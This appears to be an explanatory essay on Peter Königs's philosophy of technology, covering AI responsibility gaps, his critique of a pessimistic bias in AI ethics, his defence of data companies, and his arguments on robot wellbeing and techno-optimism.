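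Champagne thinks that Matthias had already established much of this, and he complains that Königs calls Matthias's account unclear without explaining why. The complaint is fair, since Königs gives the matter only one sentence. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that it will eventually work well, but cannot predict what it will do in a given situation. However, the example does not show what Champagne needs it to, because a manufacturer who cannot predict each trip can still make sure that the doors never open between floors, and deserves blame for failing to.

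Champagne answers that only autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, creates gaps. But he also writes that nobody has yet built robots capable of making their own decisions, so this moves the problem from self-driving cars to hypothetical machines. Somebody would still have to decide to release those machines. Champagne compares them to a cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction, and he asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we wouldn't, which suggests that anyone who did would be reckless, and Königs agrees that reckless people are to blame. Champagne comes close to accepting this when he says that we can refrain from releasing autonomous robots or demand that the people who release them answer for it.

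The argument about the value of assigning responsibility has a similar limit. It is important to be able to blame people who have done wrong, but if everyone took due care, it is less obvious that having no one to blame is a problem. We already think this way about many accidents with ordinary machines.

### What should the term mean?

Königs returned to the term in *What even are AI-generated responsibility gaps?*, where he criticises existing definitions and proposes a simple and a composite one instead. The database csauthors.net, in its entry *Peter Königs*, lists the article under *AI and Ethics* for April 2026. By then philosophers had begun to find many other kinds of gap. *Beyond Responsibility*, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's announcement of a workshop that month, mentions gaps in retribution, achievement, meaningfulness and authorship.

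Königs had already objected to several definitions of a responsibility gap in 2022. If a gap meant only that nobody is responsible according to our everyday practice of assigning responsibility, we could close it just by changing the practice. He thinks most pessimists fear something worse, that nobody really is responsible. For the same reason, he does not count cases in which somebody is responsible but we can't work out how much as gaps.

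The labels "simple" and "composite" fit the choice of definitions Königs described in his footnote on Köhler and co-authors. On the simple definition, a responsibility gap exists when a system's autonomy means that nobody is responsible. The composite definition also requires that this be bad. Someone who uses the simple definition can accept that gaps exist and then ask whether they matter, as Königs did in 2022. On the composite definition, Champagne is right that every gap is a problem, but pessimists have to show that something is bad before they can call it a gap. Under either definition, then, pessimists still have to show that it is bad when nobody is responsible.

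Two other philosophers describe the problem differently. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Königs, by contrast, distinguishes epistemic problems from responsibility gaps. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He understands responsibility as answerability rather than blameworthiness. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he owes the family an explanation and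 would wrong them by dismissing the death as nothing to do with him. If a self-driving lorry kills somebody, the people who may have to answer for it include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many.

Kiener's view can be combined with Königs's. Königs asks whom we may justly blame, and several people can owe the victims of an accident an answer even if nobody deserves blame for it. Kiener also adds a point missing from Königs's treatment of careful people. If the careful engineer has to answer to the bystanders her vehicle injured, she can give them much of the respect that Sparrow demanded, even though she is not to blame.

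## What has he argued about data companies, robots and the field of AI ethics?

Königs thinks philosophers have exaggerated other dangers of AI besides responsibility gaps. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Königs (2025) tries to explain why a whole field would make this mistake. He looks at how AI ethics works as an academic discipline and mostly sets aside whether particular worries are justified. Philosophers of science have long asked which rules and rewards help researchers find the truth, and he asks the same about AI ethics.

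He describes a literature about opaque algorithms, lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and the fear of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines get worse at making them. The benefits of AI tend to get a passing mention, followed by a "but". Reasons for optimism mostly come from outside academic philosophy, for example from essays by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

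### Why the field is so gloomy

Königs blames three features of the field, which he calls "subject-matter", "positive impact" and "incentives". By subject-matter he means that AI ethicists start with a technology that is new or expected soon and comment on it, whereas most philosophers start with an open question, such as what justice is or whether people have free will, and try to answer it.

"Positive impact" is his name for an unwritten rule against papers that merely report good effects. His first example is the fall in global poverty. It plausibly makes the world more just, but a philosophy paper that argued only this would seem odd, and reviewers would probably reject it even if they agreed with it. He expects the same response to a paper arguing that ChatGPT is good for educational justice because it gives everyone cheap learning materials, or that self-driving cars are good for social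 justice because poorer people gain most from cheaper transport. Philosophers can make such points as part of a larger argument, for instance against restricting the technology. But they can't publish a paper just to say that a new AI application is excellent, though they can publish one just to say that it is very worrying.

He gives a real example of a paper about AI's harms. Andrew Rebera and co-authors open a recent paper by noting that the literature has identified many harms of AI but has missed one. This seems a normal way to begin, but it would seem strange for a paper to list the known benefits of AI and then add a new one.

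The incentives are common in academia. Researchers have to publish to keep their jobs, so AI ethicists who have nothing critical to say can't just stay silent. They also need grants, and Königs thinks they can get them only by presenting AI as a source of ethical problems that need research.

Königs thinks all three features are needed to produce the pessimism. If AI ethicists had long-standing puzzles, they could work on those. If journals accepted positive papers, optimists could write them, and if nobody had to publish, people without complaints could write less. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that ethicists in general exaggerate moral problems. Königs thinks this may be true, but that other ethicists can avoid this by writing about whether morality is objective instead of commenting on current events.

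He admits that AI ethicists also propose solutions, reply to each other's warnings and discuss subjects that are not mainly about harm, such as whether a robot could be a friend. But proposing a solution assumes that there is a problem, and he thinks replies usually get less attention than the papers they answer. His own article on responsibility gaps, a reply of this kind, is an exception.

### Is there really such a rule?

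Königs calls the publishing rule conjectural. Apart from the impression that papers expressing approval would look odd, his main support for the rule is that it would make sense. Good news usually gives readers little more than a reason to be pleased, while bad news gives them a reason to act, and journals may reasonably prefer papers with practical consequences. This explains why editors might adopt such a rule, but does not show that they have.

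Researchers could test the rule by sending reviewers pairs of short papers that are equally well argued and differ only in whether they report a harm or a benefit, then comparing the recommendations. Journals could also check whether they reject optimistic submissions more often than pessimistic ones of similar quality. If they rarely receive optimistic papers, the cause might be authors' expectations, or that few AI ethicists are optimists. Counting pessimistic articles would confirm that the field is pessimistic but wouldn't show why.

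People who build AI seem to lean in the opposite direction from people who criticise it. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examined the statements about social impact that researchers submitted with their papers to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The researchers were instructed to discuss both good and bad outcomes, but they tended to say more about the good ones, and some left out the bad ones altogether. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) suggests that such authors may be thinking of how peer reviewers will judge them. This difference between builders and critics fits the idea that what researchers write depends partly on what their field rewards, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people tend to like the things they work on.

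### From gloom to bias

Königs argues that AI ethics gives a misleadingly gloomy picture because it leaves out the good side and probably exaggerates the bad side. The gloom alone would not show that the field is wrong.

He illustrates the first fault with the example of a traveller who comes back from England and talks only about the weather, London hotel prices, the decay of old industrial towns and the state of the railways. Everything she says may be true, but her listeners will get the wrong idea of the country. In the same way, AI ethics could mislead people even if every worry in the literature were justified.

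The comparison works only if people take AI ethics as an overall verdict on AI. If the traveller's friends had asked her what to watch out for, her answer would have been fine. Researchers who study the side effects of medicines publish mostly bad news, and few people conclude that medicine does more harm than good. But AI ethicists do not present their field as the study of side effects, so the risk of misunderstanding is greater.

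The charge of exaggeration is more serious. Königs understands bias as a systematic tendency to depart from the truth in one direction, and he gives three reasons to expect it in AI ethics. The AI ethicist's main tool is finding moral problems, and people tend to see problems that suit the tools they have. People who are rewarded for defending a view will defend it more often than the evidence warrants. And optimists may avoid a field that requires them to write about dangers, which leaves it to people who were sceptical of AI from the start.

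He adds that ethicists often join large research projects to give engineers moral guidance, as he did in Aachen. He says they have to find something to worry about because they can't just praise the project.

Other critics see the opposite danger. *Empirical AI Ethics* (2025) reports the accusation that AI ethics often serves companies through "ethics washing", working as public relations more than as protection against harm. An ethicist whose project depends on a company may well feel pressure to reassure people. Both accusations could be true, since journals may reward worry and sponsors may reward reassurance, but Königs's argument covers only the first pressure.

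Königs offers two examples of overstated worries, though reluctantly, because he knows that most of his colleagues disagree. One is responsibility gaps, which he suspects may not exist. The other is the "black box" problem in medicine, which is that nobody can follow how a deep-learning system reaches a diagnosis. He accepts that there may be a real problem here but sides with a minority who think it matters most whether the diagnosis or treatment works. Human doctors often can't explain their judgements either, and patients don't find this suspicious.

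### The comparison with the replication crisis

Königs compares AI ethics with the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in psychology, medicine and other sciences do not hold up when researchers repeat the studies. Journals in these fields preferred striking new results to repetitions of earlier studies or findings of no effect. Scientists needed publications, so some manipulated their data until they had a striking result, and a few invented one. In his view, AI ethics similarly combines career pressure with a preference for one kind of paper.

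Königs points out two differences between AI ethics and the sciences. He does not accuse AI ethicists of dishonesty, and he has only indirect evidence of a problem, from the way the field works, whereas failed replications are direct evidence that something went wrong in the sciences. He doubts that ethics could ever have an equivalent of a failed replication, since philosophers would go on disagreeing about whether a moral objection had been refuted.

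That may be too pessimistic about the evidence. Many worries about AI include factual predictions, such as that a technology will put certain people out of work or make doctors worse at their jobs. Somebody could collect these predictions from older papers and check how many came true. This would not settle the moral questions, but if the predictions had mostly been too gloomy, Königs would have some of the direct evidence he lacks.

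### Could the negativity be useful?

Königs answers two objections. The first is that biased individuals can make up a reliable group. Philosophers of science call this "Mandevillian intelligence", after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in *The Fable of the Bees* that private vices can benefit society. The standard example is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If scientists with this bias each stubbornly defend a different theory, the group examines many theories thoroughly and the errors may cancel out.

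Königs replies that this depends on people being biased in different directions. The pressures in AI ethics push everyone who gives in to them towards pessimism, so their errors don't cancel out. He does not claim that every AI ethicist is biased. He thinks that anyone who expects individual faults to produce a reliable group should have to show how. If optimists stay out of the field, it is unbalanced from the start, even if each member reasons well.

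The second objection is that the field's bias is welcome, because technology companies are too enthusiastic about AI and society may need a profession that is too critical. Königs agrees that the industry probably oversells its products and plays down legitimate concerns. But he would find it suspicious if an institute for AI ethics advertised that it made AI look more problematic than it is. He also thinks that true answers to philosophical questions are valuable in themselves, so a field designed to exaggerate would lose something even if the exaggeration did some good.

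His main reply is that, besides ethicists and companies, the debate includes lawmakers and officials who are keen to regulate, professional associations that want to keep out labour-saving technology, and a public that underestimates how much such technology benefits the economy. People also tend to prefer the status quo and to fear losses more than they value gains. It is therefore unclear whether society would be too positive or too negative about AI without the ethicists, and Königs thinks one could plausibly argue that it needs more optimism. He wants AI ethicists to act as neutral referees, partly because other groups would then trust them more.

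This reply is persuasive against anyone who is sure society needs a counterweight, but it does not show that society is too gloomy. He lists forces on one side without weighing them against the money and publicity on the other. The reply also supports neutrality only if ethicists can achieve it, and his own account suggests this will be hard.

### What follows from the argument

The fact that so many experts have found so many problems with AI would normally be good evidence that AI is highly problematic. Königs concludes only that if the experts are biased, it is weaker evidence or none at all. He uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor has no new information about the patient, but he should trust his diagnosis less until he has checked it.

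This is a kind of debunking argument, the subject of Königs's dissertation. He cautions that it does not justify dismissing a particular warning about AI because of the incentives of the person who gave it, just as the replication crisis does not justify ignoring every striking result in psychology. Each claim still has to be judged on its merits. So the argument matters less to specialists, who can check a warning for themselves, than to politicians, journalists and others who rely on the general impression the field gives.

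The problem is also hard to fix. The sciences responded to the replication crisis with measures such as registering studies in advance and publishing findings of no effect. Königs sees no such remedy for AI ethics, because each cause of the negativity is reasonable in itself. Ethicists should comment on new technology, journals have reason to discourage papers with no practical point, and a different system of academic rewards might be worse. He recommends that authors watch for the bias in themselves, that reviewers examine alleged problems more strictly, and that ethicists involve AI developers in their projects. A more drastic option, which he calls nuclear, is to shrink the field on purpose. He thinks the field may have more researchers than serious problems for them to study.

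### Data companies

A year before the negativity paper, Königs defended the heavily criticised companies that practise "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for the business of collecting, analysing and selling data about the people who use a company's products. Venkatesh (2021) explains in *Surveillance capitalism* that Zuboff regards Google as the first company to do this, followed by Facebook and more recently by firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Venkatesh compares the relation between these companies and their users to the one Karl Marx described between industrial capitalists and workers.

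In *In Defense of "Surveillance Capitalism"* (2024), Königs disputed the grim view of data companies' business, including complaints about targeted advertising, politics, mental health and privacy. A typical worry is that companies use what they know about people to manipulate them. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe this as a growing public concern. Königs's paper fits his later account of what philosophers can publish, because he presents his approval of the companies as a defence against their critics.

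His leniency towards companies is compatible with his criticism of government surveillance, because his main worry about governments was wrongful law enforcement, and companies don't put people in prison. But a government can demand the data that a company holds, and his objection to officials reading private data would also apply to a company's employees.

Lundgren (2025), in *The Risk of Surveillance Capitalism*, took up the subject a year later in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*.

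### Robots and wellbeing

The title of another 2025 paper, *No wellbeing for robots (and hence no rights)*, outlines an argument. Nothing can be good or bad for a robot, so it has no wellbeing. Rights protect beings with wellbeing, so a robot has no rights either.

The usual reason for denying that robots have wellbeing is that they are not conscious. If a machine feels nothing, it seems nobody can make its life worse. But some well-known theories of wellbeing do not mention feelings. According to desire-satisfaction theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whatever that person feels about them.

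Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini use these theories to reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that large language models seem to lack consciousness but argue that the models have wellbeing under both kinds of theory, as Veit explains in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* Anyone who agrees with Königs then has to either explain why consciousness matters even though these theories leave it out or reject the theories.

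Königs had already written about this part of the problem in *Why Be a Subjectivist About Wellbeing?* (2022). Subjectivists think that what is good for people depends on their own attitudes, such as what they want or value. This view makes the question about robots harder. If wanting something only means being disposed to pursue it, a machine that pursues a goal has the right kind of attitude, and success would be good for it. A chess program would then be worse off whenever it lost, which is hard to believe. Subjectivists can avoid this result by requiring that the attitudes belong to a conscious being, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would ask for an independent reason for that requirement.

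Even if robots have no wellbeing, they might still have rights. Philosophers who base rights on the capacity to reason and choose, rather than on interests, could deny that rights require wellbeing. They would still have to show that a machine can choose in the relevant sense, so their view would give little support to rights for today's robots.

Königs has also worked on how technology affects human wellbeing. He and Matthew Dennis, a philosopher at TU Eindhoven, edited *The Future of Digital Well-Being*, a collection announced for September 2026. Its subjects include social media addiction and the risks and benefits of AI companions.

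### Is he an optimist?

Königs often defends technology against its critics, so he might be called a techno-optimist. He discussed what that word means in a 2022 reply to John Danaher. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* had defined the view as the belief that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Königs objected that people who expect technology to make the world much better are surely optimists, even if they have no opinion on whether the world will then contain more good than bad.

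Königs defines optimists as people who believe that, given how good or bad the possible effects of technology are and how likely they are, we should prefer having the technology to doing without it. The definition also applies to a single technology. Someone who believes that a technology will probably do a lot of good and has a small chance of doing slight harm is an optimist about it. But if they believe it has an 80 per cent chance of doing good and a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, they are a pessimist, even though they think a good outcome far more likely. Königs remarked that calling oneself optimistic about AI on those odds would sound like a cynical joke.

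He did not say that technology as a whole, or AI in particular, meets his definition. He agreed with Danaher that optimism is hard to justify, because nobody can predict the effects of technology well. Even with good predictions, people would have to decide which risks are worth taking. He left open how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI. In the negativity paper, Königs also writes that his criticism of AI ethics is not a positive case for AI, which could still turn out to be bad on the whole.

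He also says there that he does not count catastrophic risk among the inflated worries. He considers even a small chance of a superintelligence that could cause catastrophic destruction important, and he refers readers to Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have all written books about the danger. This fits his definition of optimism, under which a small chance of harm can outweigh many likely benefits if the harm is large enough.

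In 2022, Königs belonged to a project group on regulatory theories of AI at ZEVEDI, a German research centre for responsible digitalisation. In the negativity paper, he lists eager regulators among the forces that hold technology back, and he doubts that society would gain if ethicists of technology were biased towards more caution and more rules. He objects here to a general bias in favour of regulation, which is compatible with strict rules on a technology that might cause a catastrophe.
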